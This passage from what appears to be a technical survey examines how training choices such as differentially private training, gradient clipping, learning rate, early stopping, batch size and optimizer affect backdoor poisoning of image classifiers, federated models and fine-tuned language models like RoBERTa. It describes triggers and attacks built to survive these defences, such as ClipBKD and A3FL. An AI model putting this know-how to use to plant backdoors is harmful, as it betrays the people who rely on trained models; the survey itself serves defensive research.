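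J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

The bound holds because changing one example changes the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels, so it changes by at most the same factor. Changing k examples amounts to k single changes, and their factors multiply to at most e^(kε). The same limit on changes in the probability of any outcome is called *group privacy*.

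This applies to a backdoor if we set the cost to 1 when a patched frog is not classified as a bird and to 0 when it is. The expected cost is then the attack's failure rate. If models trained on clean data classify 1% of patched frogs as birds, the failure rate is 99%.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor e^(kε) is about 2.7, so the failure rate must stay above 36%. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for negative costs, which limits how much the attacker can gain. This second bound is much stronger in this example, since it lets the attack success rate rise from 1% to at most 2.7%.

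With ε = 1 and k = 250, the factor is e^250, or about 4 × 10^108. The theorem then guarantees only that the failure rate stays above 99% divided by that number, which is practically zero, and its limit on the success rate is far above 100%. It therefore gives no protection here, although the attack might still fail for other reasons.

If attack success starts at 1%, the differential privacy guarantee keeps it below 50% for up to 39 poisoned examples when ε = 0.1, but for only three when ε = 1. Covering the 75 patched images of the CIFAR-10 attack would require an ε of about 0.05.

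DP-SGD gives a weaker guarantee than pure differential privacy because its δ is not zero. Under pure differential privacy, the lower bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many examples are poisoned. In this case, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the DP-SGD bound reaches zero at 93 poisoned examples.

The theorem covers even adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the training data and the whole procedure, including the noise distribution but not the values drawn from it. They also designed attacks on two simpler private methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. These attacks worked with enough poisoned data but did less damage than the theorem allows. Either differential privacy protects more than the theorem shows, or stronger attacks exist.

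### A certificate that covers the trigger too

The bound from Ma and colleagues compares clean and poisoned training on the same triggered image, so it doesn't rule out errors that the trigger already causes in models trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a certificate that covers both the attacker's changes to the training data (up to R examples added or removed) and limited changes to the test image.

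The trainer trains many models with DP-SGD, adds random noise to the test image and takes a vote among the models. The certificate guarantees that the winning class will not change if the attacker stays within the two limits.

Earlier certificates often described the privacy of training with one pair of numbers, ε and δ. The new method uses the *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε, so it loses less information when it combines thousands of training steps with the noise on the test image. The method also analyses R changes together, with one case for each split between additions and removals, or R + 1 cases in total.

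In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise multiplier was 3, the clipping norm was 1 and batches had 128 images on average. The poisoning tests used 8 epochs, or about 3,125 steps. A rough calculation shows what these settings can guarantee. With this much noise, each step is close to adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ, where γ is the chance that an image is in the batch. Changing R images then shifts the distribution of trained models by at most about

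Rγ√T / σ = 0.048R

standard deviations. If 99% of the models vote for one class, that class still wins after a shift of up to 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 48 images. By the same approximation, ε for a single image is about 0.15 when δ = 0.00001, and ordinary group privacy would cover only about 25 images. The new analysis roughly doubles the guarantee in this case, but 48 images are still only 0.1% of the training set.

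The certificate takes a lot of computation. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of models make the same prediction for an image, a trainer needs about 460 models that all make that prediction.

The guarantee may also fail to cover a visible trigger. One MNIST experiment allowed changes to the test image of length up to 0.2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a trigger that turns even one black pixel white makes a change of length at least 1.

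The 2026 paper also corrects an error in a certificate that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. They assumed that the sum of the clipped gradients could change by at most one clipping norm, however many examples the attacker changed. But r examples can change it by r clipping norms, so their guarantee was too strong.

A trainer can also add noise to the images themselves. Borgnia and colleagues prove that averaging k images before adding noise strengthens the guarantee, making ε at least k times smaller than adding the same noise to single images would. Each image makes up only 1/k of the average, so less noise is needed to hide it.

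### Does the protection come from clipping or noise?

Experiments have often found protection that the theorem does not guarantee, so researchers have disagreed about where it comes from. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on the gradients of poisoned examples than on privacy.

The experiment started with a small network that had already learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of clothing in ten classes. One percent of the images then received a white square in the corner and the label "coat", and the network trained for 20 more epochs. The squares ranged from one pixel to 14 by 14 pixels. In the early epochs, the gradients from the poisoned images were much longer than those from the clean images and pointed in different directions. These differences shrank as the network learned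 the trigger.

Clipping therefore probably matters most before the network has learned the trigger, and it may delay a backdoor without preventing it. The experiment may also exaggerate the usual difference in gradient length. A network that has already learned the clean images has small gradients on them, so the gradients from falsely labelled images are larger by comparison than they would be in training from scratch.

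Hong and colleagues also compared the effects of clipping and noise on an attack that uses random false labels and no trigger. They trained a simple classifier to tell coats from dresses and added mislabeled examples equal to 40% of the clean data. The attack reduced accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and by 1.1% with a clipping norm of 4. Adding noise to clipping gave no further benefit. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack with optimized poison, and a clipping norm of 2 increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

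They also report that DP-SGD blocked a targeted attack with a single poisoned image and forced the attacker to use more poison when several images were allowed. In the later comparison covered in the previous section, Borgnia and colleagues found that a targeted attack still succeeded 86% of the time against DP-SGD with little noise.

### An audit with poisoned data

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning to test privacy guarantees. They trained hundreds of models with and without k poisoned examples and measured how reliably a test could tell the two groups apart. If the test flags a share p₀ of one group and p₁ of the other, then, apart from statistical error, ε must be at least

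ln(p₀ / p₁) / k

A higher value means the poison changed the models more. With 500 models in each group, the highest measurable value was 4.54.

The first test used a standard backdoor on T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, with a 5-by-5 white square as the trigger. With clipping and no noise, the measured value was at most 0.11, so clipping was enough to make this backdoor hard to detect in the models, even without any formal privacy. This value does not measure attack success, and the audits focused on very small amounts of poison.

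Jagielski and colleagues then designed ClipBKD, a backdoor attack meant to work despite clipping. A standard backdoor depends on long gradients, which clipping shortens. ClipBKD uses an input that points in the direction in which the training data vary least, scaled to the size of a normal input. Clean gradients hardly vary in that direction, so even a short poisoned gradient stands out. The attacker adds up to eight copies of this input, all with the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

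The table shows the measured values for a two-layer network with ordinary random starting weights. Without noise, there is no formal guarantee.

| Fashion-MNIST | Clipping norm 0.5 | Clipping norm 1 | Clipping norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Noise for ε = 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Noise for ε = 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that their results are more sensitive to the clipping norm than to the noise. Reducing the clipping norm from 2 to 0.5 had a larger effect than adding enough noise for ε = 4. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% in every case.

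Their other data set does not support this conclusion as well. Purchase-100 contains shopping records of customers in 100 groups:

| Purchase-100 | Clipping norm 0.5 | Clipping norm 1 | Clipping norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.52 | 3.08 | 4.52 |
| Noise for ε = 4 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Noise for ε = 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Here noise had the larger effect, and with noise the clipping norm hardly mattered. Training on this data used a higher learning rate and more epochs, which according to the paper made the random starting weights less important. On Fashion-MNIST, these random differences between models may have hidden much of the poison's effect. When every model started from the same weights and was trained without noise, ClipBKD reached the maximum of 4.54 at all three clipping norms, so clipping alone doesn't stop an attacker who plans for it.

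### A direct test on patch triggers

According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023), Jagielski and Oprea claimed in 2021 that differential privacy itself can't defend against poisoning, and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise.

Razmi and colleagues tested several private methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4 patch on half of the images in one class and relabeled those images as another class. On CIFAR-10, this was 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. They measured attack success only on patched test images from the first class.

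The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final classification layers. They left out augmentation, which could have weakened the attacks. Without differentially private training, clean accuracy was 91.24% and attack success was 98.1%.

More noise in DP-SGD lowered both clean accuracy and attack success, at a rate that depended on the optimizer. The effect of the clipping norm was irregular. With a learning rate of 0.01, a small clipping norm and a lot of noise, attack success followed a different pattern than in the other runs. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could barely learn normal images here but still learned the repetitive, striking trigger. Stronger clipping may therefore favour the trigger when it slows learning of the main task too much.

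They also tested three methods other than DP-SGD:

- *PATE* splits the training data among many "teacher" models, 200 by default. The teachers vote on the labels of a separate set of images, and a "student" model trains on the results. Noise in the votes provides privacy.
- *ALIBI* adds noise to the labels and then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the original labels during training.
- *LP-2ST* trains in two stages. For the second stage, it randomly replaces some labels, choosing only from the classes that the first model considers most likely.

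ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the privacy of labels, so their values of ε are not comparable with those of DP-SGD. LP-2ST could resist dirty-label poison through its first model. If that model classifies a patched frog correctly and gives "bird" a low probability, the second stage can't keep the false label "bird". This defense fails if the first model has already learned the trigger.

PATE gave the best results overall, but it ran without noise and therefore without privacy. Its protection came from splitting the data among teachers and requiring a high level of agreement between them, set at 180 of 200 votes in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. If the teachers disagree about a patched image, the student doesn't train on it. This supports the view that a private method's protection can come from parts unrelated to privacy.

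DP-SGD was also effective when the attacker poisoned less. Razmi and colleagues reduced the poison on CIFAR-10 to 10% of one class, or 500 images, and looked for the weakest privacy that kept attack success at 1% or below:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.02% | No guarantee | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 | 59 seconds |
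| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 seconds |

The theorem can't explain the result for DP-SGD. With 500 poisoned images and ε = 2, the factor e^(kε) is e^1000, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The protection must come from how clipping, noise and the other settings affect this particular attack, so it may not extend to an attack designed to work despite them.

Two aspects of the experiment may also make private training look better than it would be in practice. The pretrained part of the network stayed fixed, so the model could not develop new features for the trigger. Razmi and colleagues also chose their settings based partly on attack success, which a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure.

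The results show that DP-SGD can prevent a simple patch backdoor with moderate drawbacks. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from noise and how much from clipping, since the main tests varied one while the other was present.

### More poison and softer labels

In *HaS-Nets*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) tested gradient shaping on Fashion-MNIST by training a convolutional network with DP-SGD. A noise level of 1.0 prevented the backdoor when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but attack success reached 85.9% when 3% was poisoned.

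They also softened the labels on the poisoned images, as label smoothing does but more strongly. For example, the target class might get a probability of 0.4 and each of the other nine classes 0.067. This attack works only if the trainer accepts probabilities as labels.

Against a simpler network trained with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise level of 0.01, attacks using ordinary poisoned labels succeeded 10% to 20% of the time. Softened labels raised the success rate to about 63%, though the results varied greatly from epoch to epoch. In the convolutional network, ordinary labels worked better, and more noise made softened labels less effective.

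Ali and colleagues suggest that softened labels produce shorter gradients, which survive clipping. This explanation is incomplete because clipping never shortens a gradient below the clipping norm, so a short gradient can't move the weights further in a single step than a long one that has been clipped. Softened labels may help because they are easier to match, requiring only a modest preference for the attacker's class. Ali and colleagues' explanation for the convolutional network is more convincing. If softened labels produce shorter gradients, the same amount of noise hides those gradients more easily.

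### The cost in clean accuracy

The convolutional network in *HaS-Nets* had a clean accuracy of 91.1% with ordinary training. DP-SGD reduced it to 86.1% at a noise level of 1.0 and to 81.3% at a noise level of 0.1. More noise would normally reduce accuracy more, so the two figures may be swapped, or other differences between the runs may have mattered more than the noise.

Razmi and colleagues report a smaller loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.6 percentage points at ε = 2. At ε = 1, they report a loss of about 10% for the methods that stopped the weaker attacks. Their network could use features it had already learned from ImageNet without noise. A network that has to learn all its features under clipping and noise would probably lose more accuracy.

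The 2026 certificate experiments also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. To recover accuracy, they used 50 augmented versions of each training image. They froze the batch normalization layers, which kept using averages from pretraining. Ordinary batch normalization mixes information from all the images in a batch, which makes it impossible to limit each image's influence separately.

This change could affect triggers even without clipping or noise. Frozen layers don't adjust to the poisoned data, so they would not amplify a rare trigger as ordinary batch normalization did in the earlier calculation. None of these experiments isolates that effect, but it is another way a private recipe might resist backdoors for reasons other than its privacy guarantee.

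## Learning rate, batch size, optimizer and length of training

Studies of learning rate, batch size and training length seem to give opposite advice on preventing backdoors. Work on fine-tuning language models recommends a low learning rate and little training, while work on federated learning recommends a high rate and more training. Much of the conflict can be explained by what a learning rate changes and whose learning rate is being set.

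### Speed, order and destination

A higher learning rate makes a network learn everything faster. It can also change the order in which the network learns different patterns. It can change the final weights too, because a deep network has many sets of weights with a low training loss.

The ridge example from earlier shows the effect of speed alone. Suppose there is no penalty, and gradient descent with learning rate η starts with no weight on the trigger. After t steps, the model has learned roughly this share of the backdoor:

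1 − e^(−2ηts)

Here s is the trigger's strength, pτ². The learning rate and the number of steps appear only as a product, so training at a tenth of the learning rate takes ten times as many steps to get the same result.

| Steps at η = 0.1 | Steps at η = 0.01 | One pixel, p = 0.1% | 3-by-3 patch, p = 0.1% | Clean feature in every example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 1% | 9% | 100% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 59% | 100% |
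| 5,000 | 50,000 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

After 5,000 steps, the model learned 63% of the one-pixel backdoor at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one, with no difference on the clean feature. The lower rate only delays the backdoor, though this comparison would make it look like a defence. The protection comes from stopping early, which works much like a ridge penalty of 1/(2ηt). For the middle row, that penalty is 0.01, and the ridge formula gave similar shares of 9% and 47%.

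In this linear model, the learning rate can't change the order of learning or the final solution. To test whether it does in a deep network, an experimenter has to remove the effect of training speed, for example by comparing attack success at the same clean accuracy or by training at each rate until the loss stops falling. Using the same number of epochs is not enough. The amount of poison, the trigger and the other settings should also stay the same, including weight decay, which changes the effective learning rate in networks with normalization layers.

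### A high learning rate can postpone a patch

People who train neural networks often start with a high learning rate and lower it later, which is called *annealing*. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) studied why this works in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. They trained a WideResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. A network that started at a rate of 0.01 was ahead of one that started at 0.1 until epoch 60, when both rates were scheduled for their first cut. The high-rate network then overtook it and finished with 90.41% accuracy, compared with 84.93% for the low-rate network.

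Their explanation is that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns. They prove this for a two-layer network and artificial data with two kinds of pattern. The first is noisy. A straight boundary separates its two classes, but the network needs many examples to find it. The second is easy to memorize and consists of three almost identical directions, with the middle one belonging to one class and the outer two to the other. No straight boundary can separate these classes, but a network can learn them from few examples.

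In the simplest version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the memorizable pattern and 60% contain both. At a low learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the memorizable pattern. The examples that contain both then have a low loss and small gradients, so the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% that contain only that pattern.

At a high learning rate, the noise in each step keeps changing which hidden units respond to an input, so the network can't keep the memorized solution, which needs a precise arrangement of these units. It learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the examples first and memorizes the second pattern only after the rate falls. With N examples in d dimensions, its final error is smaller than that of the network trained at a low rate by a factor of roughly √(d/N), ignoring logarithms. The proof adds Gaussian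 noise to each step in place of the noise from random batches.

Li, Wei and Ma then tested the idea on photographs. They left 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images unchanged and added a 7-by-7 patch to the centre of the other 40,000. Each time one of these 40,000 came up, the network saw the patch alone with probability 0.2 and the patch on the photograph with probability 0.8. The patch was a fixed random pattern plus a small adjustment that depended on the image's class, so it predicted the correct label.

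One network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then 0.004 for another 30. A second used 0.004 throughout. A third also used 0.004 but had random noise added to the inputs of its hidden units. The noise faded after epoch 30.

| Training | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy on images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| High rate, then low | 95.35% | 87.61% |
| Low rate | 92.83% | 69.89% |
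| Low rate with noise | 94.43% | 81.36% |

The low-rate network learned the patch very quickly, while the other two learned it only after epoch 30. To check that the high rate wasn't simply better in general, the experimenters also trained on clean data alone. At the low rate, accuracy was 65% with 10,000 clean images and 83% with all 50,000. Training on the patched data gave 69.89%, so the network had gained little from the photographs that came with a patch. At the high rate, accuracy was 76% with 10,000 clean images and 90% with all 50,000, and training on the patched data gave 87.61%.

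These patches resemble triggers in being small, repetitive and informative about the label. In other ways the experiment is far from an attack:

- The patch appears in about 80% of the training images, whereas a typical attacker poisons a few percent or less.
- Its label is always correct, as in clean-label poisoning, and every class has its own version.
- The versions differ so slightly that a simple classifier can't easily tell them apart. A black-and-white square that no clean image contains is much easier to fit.
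- The experimenters adjusted the patch until the two rates treated it differently. They report that on the wrong scale, both networks would ignore it or both would overfit to it.

The third difference matters most. In the theory, a high learning rate delays the memorizable pattern because that pattern requires a delicate arrangement of hidden units. An ordinary trigger doesn't require one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same delay. Even in this experiment, the high-rate network learned the photographs better but still learned the patch in the end.

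Later work has continued to treat high rates as a form of regularization. Lachnit and Karame cite a 2023 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, for this view. It is not obvious that a preference for sparse features would hurt an attacker, since a patch trigger is itself a simple feature. (High rates may also lead to flatter regions of the loss surface, which the next section covers.)

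### Stopping before a language model learns the trigger

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proposes stopping fine-tuning after the model has learned its main task but before it learns the trigger. The paper describes a "moderate-fitting" stage, in which the model learns the features that most training examples share, and a later overfitting stage, in which it also learns the trigger.

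The experiments used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HSOL). The attacks inserted meaningless words such as "cf" and "mn", changed the sentence structure, added a fixed sentence, or rewrote the text in a biblical style. The defences were training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate and restricting how fine-tuning could change the model.

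In most cases each defence lowered attack success considerably and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. But neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate helped much against the structural attack on AG News. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attack's rewriting changes news texts so heavily that the model learns the trigger easily.

Their SST-2 results for the added sentence make it possible to separate the effect of a low learning rate from that of a short training run. In the next table, rows with the same value in the third column had the same product of learning rate and number of epochs.

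| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs, in millionths | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 50 | 94.89% | 99.89% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 10 | 93.03% | 86.95% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10 | 93.03% | 94.08% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5 | 90.77% | 35.20% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 5 | 91.60% | 60.75% |

Clean accuracy depends mostly on the product of learning rate and number of epochs, as in the linear model. The low rate has no advantage of its own here, since attack success was higher with the lower rate and more epochs in both matched pairs. Two pairs are too few to establish that a low rate favours the trigger, but they suggest that the low rate's benefit in these experiments came from less training overall.

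The table also shows that the gap between the two stages can be narrow. A trainer who stopped when clean accuracy levelled off would have a model with an almost perfect backdoor. Stopping early enough to keep attack success down to 35% lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, and the trainer would have no way of knowing that this was the right moment to stop.

The biblical style was harder to suppress. Training for one epoch instead of ten, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, reduced attack success from 86.18% to 61.84%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.23% to 93.79%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since Shen and colleagues found that rewriting can also mislead models trained on clean text.

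### Fewer trainable parameters, or slower training?

The third defence builds on *parameter-efficient tuning*, a family of methods that includes LoRA and adapters (small trainable layers inserted into the model). Zhu and colleagues report that neither method defends well in its usual form. The LoRA result agrees with the 2025 comparison described earlier.

They therefore added a stronger restriction. All the trainable numbers go into one long list V, and a small network generates that list:

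V = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E)))

E is a trainable vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and Proj₁ and Proj₂ are trainable layers. The bottleneck between the layers can be as narrow as a single number. With adapters and inserted trigger words on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 reduced attack success from 97.15% to 8.11% and clean accuracy from 94.51% to 93.68%.

This is a large reduction for a small loss of accuracy, but it may not come from reduced capacity. Proj₂ has at least one trainable weight for every entry of V, even when the bottleneck is a single number, so V can still take almost any value. The bottleneck clearly does affect the speed of learning, because each entry of V is a sum over the bottleneck, and with fewer terms in the sum, the same learning rate moves V less at each step. A narrow bottleneck could therefore be another way of training less. The learning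 curves are consistent with this, because at a width of 1 the model took a while to start learning even the main task. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and training the narrow version for much longer would test it.

The defence was weaker at higher poisoning rates, though only slightly for inserted words. With a bottleneck of 1 on SST-2, attack success for inserted words rose from 10.20% at a poisoning rate of 2.5% to 14.47% at 12.5%. For the structural trigger, it rose from 42.11% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 65.90% at 20%.

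Zhu and colleagues also compared their approach with four methods that look for suspicious examples or words. Against inserted words, attack success was 7.89% with their approach and 10.20% with ONION, which removes words that don't fit the sentence. Against the added sentence, it was 42.21% with their approach and 87.61% with the best of the other methods. But the best setting for their approach differed between attacks. The figure for the added sentence matches a bottleneck of 1, and the figure for the biblical style matches a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A trainer who doesn't know the attack can't choose between these settings in this way.

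This approach does not distinguish a backdoor trigger from a legitimate task that is rare in the training data, so it hinders the learning of both. To show that the two stages are a general effect, the experimenters mixed the 6,920 SST-2 training examples with 464 from AG News and poisoned none of them. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ reduced accuracy on film reviews from 94.23% to 91.93% and on news from 93.05% to 69.13%.

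### Why some image models learn the poison first

The *Anti-Backdoor Learning* experiments described earlier found the opposite order, with image networks fitting the poisoned examples before the clean ones.

To address the conflict, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the network learned the main task in the first few epochs while attack success with a patch trigger stayed low. They point out that the earlier networks were not pretrained on ImageNet and used higher learning rates. A pretrained network already extracts useful features from photographs, so it has less to learn for the main task.

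Li and Liu's theory of learning order supports the part about pretraining. In their theory, filters learn fastest the patterns they already match, so pretraining would give the clean features a head start. However, the theory assumes that filters start out random, so applying it to pretrained filters goes beyond what Li and Liu proved.

The type of trigger also matters. Neither a lower learning rate nor fewer epochs protected the pretrained VGG16 when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image. Neither method stopped the structural attack on AG News, which also changed the whole input. Pretraining may therefore help a model learn the main task before a small trigger, but not before a large one.

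Also, one group measured the loss on poisoned training images, while the other measured attack success on new images. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, but it makes the curves harder to compare.

Early stopping is thus a more plausible protection for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, but its effect can be modest even in fine-tuning. In the Imagenette experiments by Cinà and colleagues, fine-tuning ResNet18 for 10 epochs instead of 50 lowered attack success by only 11 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 5%. When a language model is pretrained from scratch, the effect of the learning rate also depends on when the poisoned data appears in training, which a later section covers.

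### When honest participants compete with attackers

In federated learning, attackers train the model alongside honest participants. Lachnit and Karame varied both groups' training settings and found that higher learning rates and more training among the honest participants made backdoors weaker.

Their analysis treats the participants as two groups. A share α of them is malicious, and the server averages everyone's updates. If each group takes one gradient step, the shared weights w change to

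w − (1 − α) η_h ∇F_h − α η_m ∇F_m

where η is the learning rate, F is the loss that each group wants to reduce, and the subscripts stand for honest and malicious. If the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the attacker prevails when η_m is more than (1 − α)/α times η_h. With 10% malicious participants, that factor is 9. Raising the honest rate forces the attacker to raise its own, and too high a rate can make the shared model collapse.

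In the formula, an attacker who can raise its learning rate in proportion cancels this advantage. But Lachnit and Karame found, in a small simulated network, that raising the honest participants' rate increased the attacker's loss, and that the attacker gained less and less from raising its own rate. They attribute this partly to the larger honest updates and partly to the regularizing effect of high rates. Only the regularizing effect applies when both rates rise together.

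The main experiments trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with the data divided among 100 participants, ten of them malicious. Ten participants took part in each round. The attackers were active for 200 rounds, starting after 1,000 clean rounds, when clean accuracy was 86.06%. The experiments tested four attacks. A3FL adapts its trigger to the way the shared model is likely to change, and Chameleon makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of the target class. DarkFed needs no real training data, and FCBA splits its trigger among the attackers.

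The table shows how many percentage points the highest attack success fell when the honest participants changed one setting. "Highest" means the attackers' best result across all tested values of the same setting on their side.

| Change by honest participants | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Epochs per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
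| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Irregular |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |

Momentum adds a fading average of earlier gradients to each step, so higher momentum acts somewhat like a higher learning rate. The batch-size results for FCBA are irregular because the shared model collapsed to chance-level accuracy in some of those runs.

The settings differ more in their effect on clean accuracy than in their benefits. Changing the number of epochs changed clean accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the attacks and by up to 6.3 for FCBA. Changing the batch size changed it by less than 1 point, apart from the FCBA collapses. The highest momentum lowered it by up to 24.8 points. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05, so the trainer could get some of the benefit with little loss of clean accuracy. A regression over all these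 runs found that the honest clients' learning rate and the number of epochs significantly affected attack success, but the five settings together explained only 19% of its variation.

More training steps by honest participants help because they pull the shared model back towards the clean task. With 50,000 images split among 100 participants, each has about 500. At the usual settings of 2 epochs and batches of 64, each participant takes about 14 steps per round. Lachnit and Karame recommend 10 epochs and batches of 32, which gives about 150 steps. They also recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that falls by 0.1% each round.

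They tested these settings against attackers who knew the settings and searched for the best response. Without any other defence, Chameleon's success during the attack fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. A3FL's success fell by only 10.3 points, and it remained at 72.8% even with FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to participants whose updates are suspiciously similar. The new settings mainly made A3FL's backdoor fade faster after the attackers left, cutting the time its success stayed above 50% by 98.6%.

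The extra training also roughly triples the computation needed to reach 80% accuracy, measured in passes over the data. Lachnit and Karame argue that total computation hardly grows because the model reached 80% in 164 rounds with the recommended settings, instead of 247, but each participant makes five times as many passes over its data per round.

Poor settings can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it at 0.02, the backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

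We can infer little from these results about an attacker who can only add poisoned data. Ordinary training applies the same learning rate to clean and poisoned examples, and extra epochs repeat both, so there are no honest steps that outweigh the poisoned ones. Advice to train more and advice to stop early can therefore both be right, for different threats.

### Batch size in ordinary training

Batch size affects centralized training in several ways at once. A smaller batch gives more steps per epoch, and each step is noisier. It also concentrates the poison, because one poisoned image makes up 6% of a batch of 16 but less than 2% of a batch of 64. (How poisoned examples are grouped is the subject of a later section.)

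Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describe software for producing backdoored models in large numbers. To demonstrate it, they trained 2,160 small networks on MNIST, 15 for each of 144 combinations of settings. They added a trigger to some of the fours and relabelled those images as fives. The trigger was one of two shapes, in a fixed or varying position and with or without rotation. The poisoning percentages ran from 5% to 50%, presumably of the fours alone, since only about a tenth of MNIST images are fours. The batch sizes were 16, 32 and 64.

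Training stopped when the loss on clean data stopped improving, which took an average of 14.1 epochs with batches of 16, 15.7 with batches of 32 and 17.9 with batches of 64. Success on triggered images was statistically similar at all three sizes. Karra and colleagues suggest that small batches let the network learn both tasks efficiently because poisoned images make up more of the batch. This is true of batches that contain poisoned images, but the average share across all batches is the same at every size.

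The networks with the smallest batches trained for fewer epochs but took about three times as many steps in total, because a batch of 16 gives four times as many steps per epoch as a batch of 64.

The experiment could easily have missed an effect on the resistance point. The averages include only networks that passed a 95% accuracy threshold, which leaves out most failed attacks. The poison was also so plentiful that, with a trigger in a fixed position, all 15 networks passed the threshold at every batch size, even at the lowest poisoning percentage. The experiment does show that when poison is plentiful, stopping at the best clean loss does not prevent a backdoor in a small network trained from scratch.

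The position of the trigger mattered more than the batch size. When one of the shapes appeared in varying positions without rotation, 13 or 14 of 15 networks passed the threshold at 5% poison but only 2 did at 50%, regardless of batch size.

### SGD and Adam

The experiments so far mostly use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight. *Adam*, another widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that usually receives small gradients can still take large steps.

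This could matter for a rare trigger. In the earlier example of 75 poisoned images among 50,000, with batches of 50, a weight that only the trigger affects receives a gradient in about 7% of batches, where the poisoned image contributes one-fiftieth of the average. With SGD, this weight moves 0.15% as far as one that every image pushes equally hard in the same direction. With Adam, the distance depends on the gradient's average divided by its root mean square. This ratio is about √0.07, or 27%, for the trigger weight and 100% for the steadily pushed one.

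Adam would then cancel most of the trigger's disadvantage from being rare, much as batch normalization did in the earlier calculation. This estimate overstates the effect for most weights, because clean images also produce gradients in the hidden layers, and Adam's division reflects those gradients instead of the trigger's. The estimate is most accurate for weights that only the trigger uses, such as those for a corner of the image that is otherwise always black, or the numbers that represent a rare word like "cf" in a language model.

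There is little direct evidence on whether Adam or SGD makes a model easier to backdoor. The TrojAI software supports both optimizers, but Karra and colleagues varied only the batch size. In Razmi and colleagues' experiments with private training, how quickly added noise reduced attack success depended on the optimizer. Li, Wei and Ma mention an artificial example by Wilson and colleagues in which Adam provably performs worse than SGD on new data, but a model can do worse on new data without being easier to backdoor. A fair test should compare the two optimizers at equal clean accuracy, because the same learning rate produces very different step sizes in each.

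## Sharpness of the loss surface

The learning rate also limits how curved the loss surface can be where training settles. *Sharpness* is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. Some researchers believe that backdoored networks end up in sharper regions than clean ones, and they have based methods for removing backdoors on this idea. If they are right, training that favours flat regions might also stop a network from learning a trigger.

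### Two measures of sharpness

Sharpness can be measured from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that appeared in the slope of the backdoor learning curve. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max (unrelated to the penalty λ), is the largest curvature in any direction. Its trace adds up the curvature in all directions.

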